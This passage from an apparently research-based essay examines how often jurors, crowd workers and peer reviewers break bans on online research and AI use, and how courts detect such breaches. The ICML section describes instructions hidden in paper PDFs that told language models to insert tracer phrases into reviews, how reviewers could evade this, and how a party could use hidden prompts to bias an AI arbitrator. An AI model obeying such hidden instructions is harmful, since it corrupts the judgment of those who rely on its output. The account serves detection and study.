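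The experiment also gives a rare check on self-report. The confederates and the questionnaire together identified 15 students, of whom only six had admitted anything on the questionnaire. A survey alone would have put the breach rate at 2.9% rather than 7.2%. This gap supports treating Thomas's English figures as minimums, though 15 American students are too weak a basis for scaling them up. The experiment may also have overcounted some breaches, since a student could have claimed to have looked online just to agree with the confederate. Carstens Namie trained the confederates to press less hard in the smallest juries for this reason.

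In the first group, five students admitted misconduct in front of the confederate and one let slip outside knowledge. In the second group, one admitted misconduct and five let slip outside knowledge. With 12 people, this difference could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the rule having made students more secretive without making them more obedient.

Another measure, a true-or-false quiz, failed altogether. It included ten facts that were online but not in the transcript, and students in all three groups marked about two of them as true. In a pilot, people who had only just read the transcript marked nearly four as true, so the quiz was evidently measuring guesses and false memories.

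Only much larger experiments could settle how well an instruction works. A researcher would need about 750 people for each version of the instruction, compared with the at least 52 that Carstens Namie had planned for, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misconduct from 6% to 3%. The researcher would need more people if members of the same jury influence one another.

### Predicting who will search

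If instructions cannot stop everyone, lawyers might try to remove the jurors most likely to search during voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors before trial. Knutson, Greene and Durham designed the Juror Internet Research Scale for this purpose in 2016. It has ten statements on topics such as looking up the parties or doing extra research even if the judge had asked jurors not to. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), for a total between 10 and 60. A high score is meant to identify a juror who will search.

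Its developers tested the scale on 221 students and 237 online workers. The ten answers were highly consistent with one another, so the scale measures one thing reliably. People with high scores tended to have less self-control and a weaker sense of obligation to obey the law, but those correlations were only about −0.2, so each trait accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. More importantly, the developers compared the scale with other questionnaires and never observed whether high scorers broke the rule.

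Carstens Namie gave the scale to her students at least a week before the mock trial. Scores did not predict who later confessed on the questionnaire or who did well on the quiz of outside facts. The only significant link with misconduct was the opposite of what the scale should predict, as students with higher scores were slightly less likely to admit online research in front of the confederate (a correlation of −0.18). One or two students could have produced this result, so it doesn't show that the scale works backwards. A technical fault and some blank answers left scores for only 155 students, and at most six people made such an admission.

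Another of her findings suggests that these correlations can be misleading. Students who scored high on a separate test of compliance with authority were somewhat more likely to be identified as having gone online. They may have been no more likely to search, but more willing to confess after a confederate had just done so. If so, the study was partly measuring willingness to admit misconduct.

Another problem with using the scale in court is that its purpose is obvious, so a prospective juror who wants to serve can simply give the right answers. It would also miss anyone who intends to obey but does not think of reading an AI summary as research.

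### Instructions to disregard what jurors have already heard

Many more experiments concern inadmissible evidence, which the law does not allow a jury to use. For instance, a witness may blurt out that the defendant has a criminal record, and the judge then tells the jury to disregard it. In a typical experiment, some mock jurors hear the forbidden fact, some hear it with an instruction to ignore it, and others never hear it. The researchers then compare the groups' verdicts.

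*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove the shift. Jurors appeared to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

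Jurors' failure to disregard evidence doesn't show that they will ignore a ban on research. A juror can choose not to search, but she may sincerely try to reason as though she had never learned a fact and still fail. Carstens Namie contrasts her students' low rate of misconduct with a conviction rate of about 45% that Steblay and colleagues found among mock jurors exposed to inadmissible evidence, and she suggests that people obey bans on conduct more readily than instructions to disregard evidence. She may be right, but the comparison can't show it, because some of those mock jurors would have convicted on the admissible evidence alone and so did not necessarily disobey an instruction.

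The research on disregarding evidence is more useful for judging what happens after a juror has seen something. The federal model instructions of 2020 tell jurors to ignore information that pops up on their screens, and a judge who keeps a jury together after one juror has used a chatbot will normally tell the others to ignore what that juror told them. These experiments give little reason to be confident that either instruction works.

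Warnings about false information are no more effective. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* tested a judge's warning that other jurors might introduce mistakes during deliberation, as a juror would by repeating a chatbot's error. The warning did not change the mock jurors' memory errors or their decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned it when asked to put the judge's instructions into their own words, and 25% said they did not remember it when asked directly. At least part of the failure was therefore due to inattention, which better wording or repetition might fix.

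Deliberation may correct some of the bias that remains after a judge's instructions. Carstens Namie describes two experiments by London and Nunez in which the judge ruled incriminating information inadmissible. Before deliberating, 60% of mock jurors in one experiment and 55% in the other favoured a guilty verdict. Afterwards, 28% and 23% did, not far above the 17% among those who had never heard the information. Experiments that measure only individual verdicts may therefore overstate how biased juries are. However, all the jurors who heard the information knew that the judge had excluded it. If a juror reads a chatbot's account of the evidence and doesn't mention it, the others won't know there is anything to object to.

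### Forbidden information, reasons and the right answer

Telling jurors to disregard evidence can increase its influence. In the University of Chicago's jury research in the 1950s, mock jurors who learned that a defendant was insured awarded more money if the judge told them to disregard the insurance than if nobody objected to its mention (recounted in Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, 2024).

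Psychologists usually explain such results by reactance or by the theory of ironic processes. Reactance is the urge to regain a threatened freedom, which makes a fact or activity more attractive because it is forbidden. According to the theory of ironic processes, a person who is trying to suppress a thought must keep checking whether she is thinking it. The checking itself brings the thought to mind when she is tired or busy, as a juror is when trying to follow complicated evidence.

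Carstens Namie favours reactance as the explanation for why five students revealed outside knowledge after hearing the federal wording, compared with one after the general ban. She thinks the third instruction avoided the problem because its reasons made the ban feel less arbitrary. Her own data give some reason to doubt the reactance explanation. She asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how tempted they had been to research the case online. Those who heard the general ban averaged 3.8, against 2.9 for the federal wording and 3.1 for the version with reasons and penalties. If naming the internet had made it more tempting, the ratings should have risen. Chance alone would not readily produce a drop from 3.8 to 2.9, though students who heard a more explicit ban may also have been more reluctant to admit temptation. On this evidence, judges need not worry much that mentioning chatbots will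 give jurors the idea of using them.

Reasons do seem to matter, and some persuade jurors better than others. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, which Carstens Namie reports, mock jurors heard about an incriminating wiretap recording. When the judge admitted it, 79% voted to convict. When the judge excluded it as unreliable, 24% did, but when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, 55% did. The mock jurors were much more willing to ignore evidence that might lead them to the wrong answer than evidence that was probably true. Similarly, Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded hearsay when told to, but that an instruction to disregard a prior conviction backfired even though the judge gave a legal reason.

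Jurors in these studies behaved as if their main duty were to find out what happened, with the rules of evidence coming second. A warning that a chatbot may be wrong appeals to this motive, but the more durable reason for a ban on AI is the parties' right to reply. This is a problem for a ban because that reason is procedural, and procedural reasons persuaded mock jurors less. However, excluding an illegal wiretap lets a probably guilty man benefit from a police mistake, while the right to reply protects both sides, and a judge can also present it as a safeguard of accuracy. She might tell jurors that a chatbot has not heard the witnesses, and that only the parties can point out what its answer missed. None of these experiments has tested such an instruction.

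Sandberg and colleagues tested four other techniques on mock jurors: raising suspicion about why someone had introduced the evidence, giving a substantive reason for ignoring it, asking jurors to commit themselves in advance, and asking them to advise future jurors on how to disregard evidence. Used together, the four lowered conviction rates in two randomised trials, one of which compared them with an ordinary instruction. A judge must appear impartial and so could not accuse one side of bad motives, but could ask jurors to promise not to consult AI, or ask them how future jurors might resist the temptation. It is still unknown whether either request would stop a juror from searching, as opposed to helping her set aside what she has heard.

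### Asking crowd workers not to use AI

The closest thing to a controlled test of a no-AI rule comes from crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for pay. In the summer of 2023, AI use was already high among workers who had not been told to avoid it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to summarise medical abstracts.

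In July 2023 a larger team tested whether asking would help. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same sort of task to 720 workers on another platform, Prolific. They divided the workers at random into nine groups. A third of the workers received no request about AI, a third received an indirect one to use their own words, and a third received a direct request not to use a language model. Within each third, some workers could copy the text freely, some saw it only as an image, and some could not copy and paste. A classifier trained on human and AI-written summaries then estimated how much AI each group had used:

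| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Without an obstacle, a direct request reduced estimated AI use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, well within the margin of error. Averaged across all three columns, it reduced use by about a quarter, which is more than chance would explain. The indirect request had no clear effect. A direct request combined with an obstacle reduced use by over 40%, but roughly one worker in six still used AI.

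The request seems to have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. In the groups without an obstacle, the share who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, a drop of four-fifths, while estimated use fell by only an eighth. The true gap is probably smaller, because each group had only about 80 workers and more of them admitted use when the direct request came with an obstacle. Averaged over all the groups, a direct request cut admitted use by about 40% and estimated use by about 24%. Admitted use still fell more than estimated use, which is the pattern Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors worried about when they found no online misconduct among jurors whom judges had warned repeatedly.

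Without relying on the classifier, the researchers also caught 31 workers through near-certain signs of AI use, such as text copied from ChatGPT along with parts of its web page, or an impossibly fast finish. Only 11 of the 31 (35%) admitted using AI, which is close to the 40% of identified students who confessed on Carstens Namie's questionnaire.

Workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Knowing that researchers were tracking AI use on these platforms made no detectable difference. Workers who ignored the request saved time and, by one measure, probably handed in better summaries. Summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, against 31% for the others.

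These figures are from 2023, and the obstacles are less effective now. Veselovsky and colleagues noted at the time that AI tools were beginning to read images and to work without copying and pasting. Today anyone with a phone can point its camera at the screen and have an AI tool read the text.

### Peer reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Unlike the crowd workers, who had promised nothing and risked little, reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI conference, had agreed to a rule and had a good deal to lose. Researchers submit papers to the conference, and other researchers, many with submissions of their own, assess them in writing. ICML's Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. The conference assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had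 chosen it or said they would accept either. Some had a reason to accept it, because ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required anyone who was an author on a paper requiring Policy A to be willing to follow it as a reviewer. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that the conference might reject all of a rule-breaker's own submissions, regardless of merit.

To detect AI-written reviews, the organisers then compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. They drew two at random for each paper and added an instruction to its PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an AI and copied its answer, because the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person also checked every flagged review.

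Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers broke the ban in 795 reviews. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Fifty-one of the reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The rest seem to have used it as an occasional shortcut, though they may just have been more careful to avoid detection in their other reviews.

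The organisers put the flagged reviews at about 1% of all reviews, which understates the breach rate. The total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed some use of AI. If half of all reviews fell under the ban, the flagged share of those would be about 2%. The method also missed many breaches. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could get around the method by rewriting the AI's text, or by asking the AI for an opinion and then writing the review herself. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may have caught only the most careless and egregious cases. It still caught 506 people, although its existence was public for almost the entire review period.

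Atito, a critic of the audit, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review in The Transmitter's *scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare ai peer reviews* (2026). Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, called them "viable and feasible". The method works well for the narrower purpose of showing that experts break a rule they have accepted, because false accusations are so unlikely. It can't show whether the promise or the penalty reduced AI use, since ICML had no comparison group without them.

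### How far this carries over to jurors and arbitrators

The crowd-work rates are a poor guide to how many jurors will consult a chatbot. The workers were paid to produce text, and AI did the tedious part for them. A juror has no summary to write, and asking a chatbot about the case won't get her home earlier. She has also sworn an oath, sat in front of the judge and the parties for days, and heard that a breach can lead to prison. These differences should make jurors less likely than Prolific workers to break the rule. But a juror has a different reason to be tempted. She wants to understand the case and get it right, and that wish may grow with the seriousness of the charge.

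The mock trial comes closer to a juror's situation, but real jurors could be more or less likely to obey than the students were. The students had no defendant in front of them, and the threats of jail in their instructions were fictional, so real jurors have more reason to obey. The gift-card draw also rewarded finding out what another jury had decided, and in a real trial there is no such decision to find. That may be why the students were more tempted to research the case in general than to look up the law, whereas real jurors are most tempted to look up legal terms. But the students' trial lasted about an hour, with a gap of about two days. A juror in a two-week trial has far more evenings in which to give in, and more evidence that might be confusing.

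The effects of different measures should carry over better than the rates do. A request alone did little among people with no reason to fear discovery, and a juror at home is also unobserved. Obstacles did more, but a court can create them only where it controls the surroundings. Carstens Namie's results modestly support explaining the ban and stating the penalty, which is worth doing even on weak evidence because it takes a judge only a few minutes.

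Arbitrators resemble the ICML reviewers more than they resemble jurors. Like the reviewers, they are experts who read long submissions alone and write reasoned judgments on them, with no one watching. An arbitrator who has agreed not to use AI has made much the same promise as a reviewer under Policy A, and faces a similar temptation to let a program summarise the submissions. There are good reasons to expect fewer breaches from arbitrators. The parties pay them, their future appointments depend on their reputation, and they sign their awards, whereas reviewers do the work on top of their own research and are normally anonymous to the people they judge. But a reviewer's own papers matter to a career too, and some reviewers broke the policy despite the risk of losing those papers.

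No one would normally run such an audit on an arbitrator either. A party could hide an instruction in its own submissions and look for the telltale phrases in the award, but it could use the same trick to make the AI favour its side, and a tribunal would probably treat it as misconduct. The method would fail with jurors because they normally give no written reasons in which a planted phrase could appear.

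## Cases in which a breach came to light

Case reports describe breaches by real jurors, including what the judge told the jury, what the juror did and how the court found out. They are poor evidence of how often jurors break the rule, because they include only breaches that somebody discovered, but they are much better evidence of how courts discover them. Courts have usually found out by accident or because the juror talked, and rarely because anyone was checking.

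### A folder on the floor in Canberra

In October 2022 the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory tried Bruce Lehrmann on a charge of sexual assault. Chief Justice McCallum (2022), in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lehrmann (No 5)*, calculated that she had warned the jury against doing its own research at least 17 times. In her opening remarks she forbade re-enactments and other private inquiries, and told jurors that if they were learning something about the trial and she wasn't there, they should not be doing it. She repeated the warning every day when she sent them home. On the first day she told them not to Google the complainant, the accused or anyone else they had heard mentioned.

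The trial lasted 12 days, and the jury then deliberated for five. One evening, while three sheriff's officers were tidying the jury room, one of them accidentally knocked a juror's document folder off a chair. The folder was a plastic box with a clear front, and when he picked it up he saw part of the title page of an academic paper, apparently about sexual assault. Nobody opened the box. The judge's staff identified the paper by searching for its date and publisher, which they could read through the plastic. The next morning the juror confirmed that they had identified the right paper.

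The paper discussed why it is unhelpful to try to count false complaints of sexual assault, why people make them, and why others disbelieve true ones. The juror said that nobody on the jury had used or relied on it. McCallum thought this claim should be treated with "some scepticism". Either side could have used the paper on the central issue in the case, and she discharged the whole jury with the agreement of both prosecution and defence. The officers later told her that the same juror had two more papers on the subject.

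The case is better evidence about detecting breaches than about whether warnings work. One juror ignored 17 warnings, but the other jurors heard them too, and some may have stayed off the internet because of them. This juror had carried a printed paper into the jury room in a see-through box, and it was still noticed only because of a clumsy movement. If the juror had read the same research on a phone, or asked a chatbot how common false complaints are, there would have been no title page to see.

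The juror may also not have regarded the article as research into the case. The daily reminder that McCallum quoted dealt mostly with publicity and with Googling the people involved, whereas the article was about sexual assault in general. McCallum's opening test clearly covered it, and the juror had gone to some trouble to get three papers on the subject. But many questions a juror might ask a chatbot are just as general, and a warning that mentions only publicity and the people involved would leave room for the same excuse.

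### A report after the verdict in London

The climate protesters in *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* stood trial at Isleworth over a plan to get through the fence at Heathrow Airport. The Court of Appeal reconstructed what happened in the jury room, referring to the jurors by number.

On 18 March 2025, the second day of deliberations, the jury complained to the judge that one of its members, almost certainly Juror 4, had decided on acquittal from the first day and would not listen to argument. On 19 March the jury unanimously acquitted one defendant, and the judge said she would accept majority verdicts on the others. That evening, between 7.50 and 7.56, Juror 5 ran seven Google searches for a co-defendant who had pleaded guilty before the trial. He opened pages from the BBC, the Daily Mail, the protesters' organisation and several other sites. Two weeks earlier he had looked up the prosecuting barrister.

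The next morning he told the other jurors about it. According to Juror 4, he said he had Googled the judge, the prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and had some "juicy information" to share over a burger after the trial. One juror said she did not want to hear it. Another said it no longer mattered, because they had already written their verdicts, and a third put his fingers to his lips. Shortly before noon the jury convicted the five appellants by 11 votes to one.

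Nobody told the judge, although two days earlier the same jury had been willing to complain to her about Juror 4's stubbornness. The jurors Thomas surveyed in 2013 were also more willing to report bullying than research. At 10.57 that night Juror 4 left a message with solicitors for two of the defendants, saying somebody on the jury had been in contempt of court. The solicitors properly informed the judge and did not call back. The following morning Juror 4 rang the court's jury office, where a member of staff told him she could not discuss what had happened in the jury room. The court then advised him that, although disclosing deliberations is generally an offence, he could lawfully write to the Registrar of Criminal Appeals. He did so four days after the verdict, in his third attempt to report the breach.

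Juror 4 was also an outsider. He had been arguing with most of the other jurors for days, and he mentioned in his email that he was not invited for the burger. On a friendlier jury, the same breach might well have stayed secret.

Police arrested Juror 5 in May 2025 and seized two phones, a laptop and an iPad. He declined to answer their questions. The forensic laboratory would accept only two devices, so the police sent the phones. They returned the laptop and iPad unexamined because he used the laptop for work and the iPad belonged to his daughter. They could access only one of the phones. They also contacted some of the other jurors. One did not recall anybody speaking about research, and the rest denied hearing anything. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found Juror 4 truthful and reliable, and concluded that all the jurors would have heard the conversation. When the court gave judgment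 in June 2026, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge Juror 5.

Jurors were much more forthcoming in an earlier case at Chester, in April 2022. Before deliberations resumed, two of them sent the judge a note saying that a juror had found information about the defendant and had tried to persuade them that they could do background research too. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant* adds that eight jurors later confirmed what he had told them. Police found searches on both his phone and his laptop, including some on the Contempt of Court Act. The Chester jurors may have been more forthcoming because they had not yet returned a verdict and two of them had reported the breach promptly, whereas any Isleworth juror who confirmed the conversation would have been admitting that she had heard it, said nothing and gone on to deliver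 a verdict. The police in *Hicks* may also have missed evidence of the kind found on the Chester juror's laptop.

### The "known unknowns"

Counsel for two of the protesters argued that the searches on the examined phone were enough to make the convictions unsafe. Even if they were not, she said, the court had to consider the "known unknowns", meaning searches that Juror 5 had probably made on devices that nobody examined.

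The Court of Appeal accepted that such searches were a real possibility. Juror 5 had said he had Googled the judge and a defence lawyer, but the examined phone held no search for the lawyer, and none for the judge until after the jury had been discharged. He had also mimed typing on a keyboard while describing his research. The court called the thoroughness of the police investigation "unsatisfactory" and remarked that police do not usually return a device simply because a suspect's solicitor says there is nothing relevant on it.

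The protesters wanted the court to resolve the uncertainty in their favour. They cited *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1721 case about a jewel that nobody could value because the defendant had wrongfully failed to return it. The 1721 court assumed that the stone was of the finest quality. They argued that the judges should likewise assume that the unexamined devices held something seriously prejudicial. The judges refused because they had to decide whether the convictions were safe, not whether the police were liable for wrongdoing. The protesters did not have to prove that a juror was actually prejudiced. It would be enough if a fair-minded and informed observer saw a real possibility of bias, but the court would not rely on speculation to find one.

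The court had several reasons for thinking the convictions safe. Juror 4's reliability "cuts both ways", since a truthful account of the conversation was also good evidence of what Juror 5 knew, and nothing in that account would have stopped Juror 5 deciding the case on the evidence. Juror 5 had been talking unguardedly, so he would very likely have mentioned anything important. There was also little damaging material for him to find, because the protesters had told the jury about their previous convictions and both sides had called extensive evidence about the protesters' organisation and its methods. The jury's notes also suggested that the verdicts were largely settled by the morning of the 19th, before the evening searches. The court admitted the new evidence and gave permission to appeal, but dismissed the appeal.

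The timing and the lack of damaging material are good reasons. The inference from what Juror 5 said is weaker. The judges wrote that there was "no reason to suppose that he withheld anything", but he had told the whole room that he was keeping something back for later. They supposed that the "juicy information" was probably just amusing, but admitted that they had no idea what it was. A juror can also be influenced by something he never mentions, and Juror 4 could report only what people said in front of him.

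The result might have been different if jurors could have found information online about the protesters that they were not supposed to know, because the court would have found it much harder to dismiss the possibility of further searches. The Hearsay article describes an Australian case of this kind, *R v K*, in which a man stood trial for murdering his first wife. After the verdict, it emerged that several jurors had gone online and discovered that this was a retrial and that he had also been accused of murdering his second wife. They had told two others, and the appeal court ordered a new trial.

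The judges in *Hicks* could narrow down what Juror 5 might have seen by considering what was online. That works less well for a chatbot, which may combine true facts misleadingly or make up a conviction, so a court cannot work out the worst possible answer by checking what is online. For the known searches, the schedule attached to the judgment lists each query and each page that Juror 5 opened, but it would not show the contents of any AI-written summary that Google may have placed above the results, which he could have read without opening a page.

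### ChatGPT in a Georgia jury pool

A court in Dallas, Georgia, began choosing a jury in June 2026 for the trial of Lacy Boles, who had pleaded not guilty to murdering her husband. On the second day, the court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting to be questioned. Bucci held the prospective juror in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled jury selection for November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

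The contempt finding implies that the judge had already told the group not to do research. It is less clear how fully he had explained the ban, and prospective jurors often hear less about it than sworn jurors do. Court TV doesn't explain how the clerk found out, but the most likely source is somebody who had heard the answer. The discovery came before any witness had testified, which limited the damage. If the prospective juror had kept quiet, the lawyers could have found out only by asking about chatbots during voir dire and getting an honest reply.

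Other reported cases of jurors using AI are scarce. The Hearsay article, written after ChatGPT came out, found no case in which a court had caught a juror consulting AI, but said the first "cannot be far off". At the end of June 2026, the National Law Review article said there were no known reports of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI, and suggested that such use had probably gone undetected.

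The nearest thing to a second case comes from Florida, where hospitals were suing three pharmacy chains over opioid sales. In December 2025, during deliberations, a juror sent the judge a note accusing another juror of bullying. She had apparently written it with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury*, which relies on a report by Law.com. Accounts differ on which juror the judge then dismissed. The ABA Journal reports that it was the accused juror, while Salvatore (2025), in *Juror Who Alleged Misconduct Dismissed From Opioid Trial*, reports that it was the accuser. The judge declared the mistrial because the jurors had failed to agree after 14 days, as KFF Health News' *Judge Declares Mistrial In Florida Hospitals' Opioid Case* (2025) reports, and not because of AI.

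To get a useful draft of her complaint, this juror would presumably have had to describe a quarrel in the jury room to Gemini. That is AI consultation, even though writing a complaint is not research and Gemini need not have told her anything about opioids. Describing the quarrel could also breach jury secrecy, the rules that protect deliberations from disclosure. She may have thought of it only as help with her English.

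Some breaches involving AI are probably reported as ordinary online research. On 16 June 2026, the day the problem in Georgia emerged, a judge in Los Angeles declared a mistrial in a former housekeeper's suit against the singer Chris Brown. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) reports that a juror had researched the case online and shared the results with the panel. A judge or reporter might not think to ask whether those results included an AI-written summary.

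### Overheard, reported or written down

In Cardiff, a juror in a murder trial struggled to understand joint enterprise, the law on when people who take part in a crime together share the blame for it. Despite his oath and the judge's instruction to do no research, he read a Guardian article about it. About a week into the trial, an usher overheard him explaining it to other jurors. The judge who later jailed him accepted that he took his duty seriously, and said that without the usher "it may be that this would never have come to light". Nation.Cymru's *Juror jailed for collapsing Cardiff murder trial* (2025) quotes his barrister as saying that he should have spoken up. He is the kind of juror the surveys would lead one to expect, since he wanted help with the law and looked for it online.

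*Man who breached Juries Act sentenced* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a juror from Swindon researched the partner of one of the victims during a November 2024 trial for sexual offences. Once deliberations began, he asked the other jurors whether they had looked the man up too, and told them the man was "really not a nice guy at all". The wording of his question suggests he thought others might have done the same. The foreperson told the court clerk, and the court dismissed the juror. The trial continued with the remaining 11 jurors, who could not agree on a verdict.

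The New Jersey case concerned a man accused of assaulting an immigration officer. The judge had told the jurors repeatedly, in writing and aloud, not to research the case. One juror researched it anyway during a recess and shared his findings in deliberations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Juror Fined $11,000 for Conducting Outside Research During Criminal Trial* (2021). Court records quoted in Law & Crime's *Juror Fined More Than $11,000 for Doing His Own Research, Causing Mistrial* show that another juror reported him and he admitted it under oath. He had looked up a uniform patch, according to the Hearsay article.

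That article also describes an English juror who had been a solicitor for more than 25 years. In a 2021 trial about events some 40 years earlier, the judge told the jury not to speculate about the size of a particular room. The juror used her iPad to look at a property website, presumably for pictures of the room. The court clerk saw her, and somebody overheard her discussing her findings with other jurors.

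Manchester Ink Link's *Juror's cell phone search in Black Lives Matter case causes mistrial* describes the New Hampshire trial of a man accused of pointing a loaded handgun at Black Lives Matter protesters. The jurors sent the judge a note asking about the meaning of "provocation", and it included a definition that did not match the one in his instructions. He asked where it came from and learned that a juror had Googled the word. This kind of discovery depends on the outside source differing noticeably from the judge's instructions. A chatbot asked for New Hampshire's legal definition might have given one much closer to the instructions, leaving the judge no reason to ask. As chatbots become more accurate, their mistakes will expose jurors less often.

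| Case | What the juror looked up | How the court learned | Did the juror tell other jurors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isleworth (*Hicks*), 2025 | A co-defendant and the prosecutor | Another juror reported it after the verdict | Yes |
| Canberra (*Lehrmann*), 2022 | Research on sexual assault | An officer knocked over a folder | Not established |
| Georgia (*Boles*), 2026 | The case, using ChatGPT | The court clerk told the judge | Yes |
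| Chester, 2022 | The defendant | Two jurors sent a note | Yes |
| Cardiff, sentenced 2025 | Joint enterprise | An usher overheard | Yes |
| Swindon, 2024 | A victim's partner | The foreperson told the clerk | Yes |
| New Jersey, sentenced 2021 | A uniform patch | Another juror reported it | Yes |
| Solicitor on an English jury, 2021 | A house on a property website | The clerk saw her, and somebody overheard her | Yes |
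| New Hampshire | "Provocation" and "aggressor" | The jury's question contained the definition | Yes |
| *R v K*, Australia | The defendant's past | Not reported, but after the verdict | Yes |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

In ten of these 11 cases, the person who did the research shared it with others. A fellow juror then reported it in four cases, and in Cardiff and New Hampshire the sharing exposed the breach in another way. These cases happened to reach the press or an appeal court, but the pattern fits broader evidence. The Conversation's *Why was the Lehrmann trial aborted and what happens next* notes that misconduct often comes to light when one juror approaches the judge about another, and a 2020 survey by Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found the same. They also analysed 260 written court opinions on jurors and new media. In the 187 that involved internet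 research, the research usually came to light because the juror had told other jurors.

Most of the jurors in the table had heard clear instructions, so ignorance of the rule is not a good explanation for what they did. It used to be a better explanation in England. The Hearsay article reports UCL research on 201 jurors, done after research became a specific offence in 2015, in which 51% thought they could look up legal terms used in the case, 24% thought they could research parties other than the defendant, and 15% thought they could look up the defendant. These figures are much worse than the 7% with dangerous misunderstandings in Thomas's 2013 survey, perhaps because the researchers asked about specific acts. The courts then tried a new notice with a picture of a prison, and nearly all of the 404 jurors surveyed in 2017 understood the most critical prohibitions. The solicitor, the Chester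 juror, the Swindon juror and Juror 5 all did their research after the courts had adopted the notice everywhere.

### Breaches that nobody mentions

A juror who asks a chatbot a question at home and tells no one would almost certainly not appear in this table. The table is therefore a biased guide to how jurors behave after breaking the rule.

Suppose that out of 1,000 jurors who do research, 200 tell another juror and 800 keep quiet. If courts learn of one in four breaches that jurors share but only one in 100 of the rest, they would discover 50 breaches by jurors who talked and eight by jurors who did not. Jurors who talked would make up 86% of the known cases, although they were only 20% of those who broke the rule.

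More generally, if a court is *r* times as likely to learn of a breach when the juror talks, the odds that a juror talked are *r* times as high among known cases as among all breaches. The table has ten cases with sharing and one without, or odds of ten to one. If *r* were 1, so that talking made no difference to discovery, about 91% of all jurors who did research would have talked. If *r* were 25, it would be about 29%, and if *r* were 100, about 9%. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and 11 cases would be too few for a precise estimate even if it were known. But *r* is probably large, because nearly every known route to discovery depends on something the juror said or wrote. We would therefore expect most known cases to involve sharing even if most jurors who look things up never mention it.

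What jurors look up may also affect whether they tell anyone about it. The jurors in Thomas's 2013 survey admitted to looking up legal terms far more often than information about the parties, but only two of the 11 cases in the table involve legal terms. A defendant's past is more interesting to talk about than a definition of recklessness, and other jurors may be quicker to see that sharing it is wrong. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance or to which trials make the news. If it isn't, jurors are least likely to be caught for the kind of research that they seem to do most often and for which a chatbot is most useful.

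Published opinions add another selection effect, because courts write them mainly when a case is appealed. In just over half of the opinions that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues analysed, the trial judge learned of the incident only after the trial, and in some the judge may never have learned of it. In their survey, by contrast, judges learned of more than half of the incidents from jurors or court staff, which suggests that many came to light during the trial. A judge who catches a breach in time can replace the juror or restart the trial, and there may be nothing left to appeal. Criminal cases made up 80% of the opinions but 69% of the incidents in the survey. American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so appeal opinions are unlikely to mention a juror whose research helped a guilty defendant go free.

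According to the Hearsay article, Queensland counts aborted trials but does not record why they were aborted, so official statistics do not show how many ended because of a breach. The article adds that many cases outside the large cities probably never reach the news.

Chatbots could make jurors who do outside research less likely to tell the others about it. A juror who doesn't understand joint enterprise may explain a newspaper article to the others partly to check that she has got it right. A chatbot will answer her follow-up questions, so she has less need to raise the subject in the jury room. But the prospective juror in Georgia evidently saw no harm in passing on what ChatGPT had written, and people who regard chatbots as an ordinary convenience may mention them freely. A rise in reported AI cases would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more jurors were consulting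 chatbots or only that more of their colleagues had learned that they should report it.

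## What courts can search and ask when they suspect a breach

A judge who learns that a juror may have consulted AI usually has little evidence at first, often one remark passed on by another juror or a clerk. To decide what to do, the judge needs to know what the juror asked, what the program answered and who else heard about it. The judge tends to weigh the report first, then question the juror, then question other jurors if necessary, and only rarely turns to devices and account records.

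### Questions to the juror

Reports of possible misconduct reach the judge through court staff, lawyers or notes from jurors, according to *Jury Misconduct* (Farb and Tyner, 2017; updated by Tyner in 2025), a guide for North Carolina judges. The judge should normally tell both sides about the report, hear their lawyers, and question the people involved one at a time in open court. North Carolina judges must investigate when there is "a substantial reason to fear" that jurors have learned something improper and prejudicial, but they may decline to pursue mere speculation.

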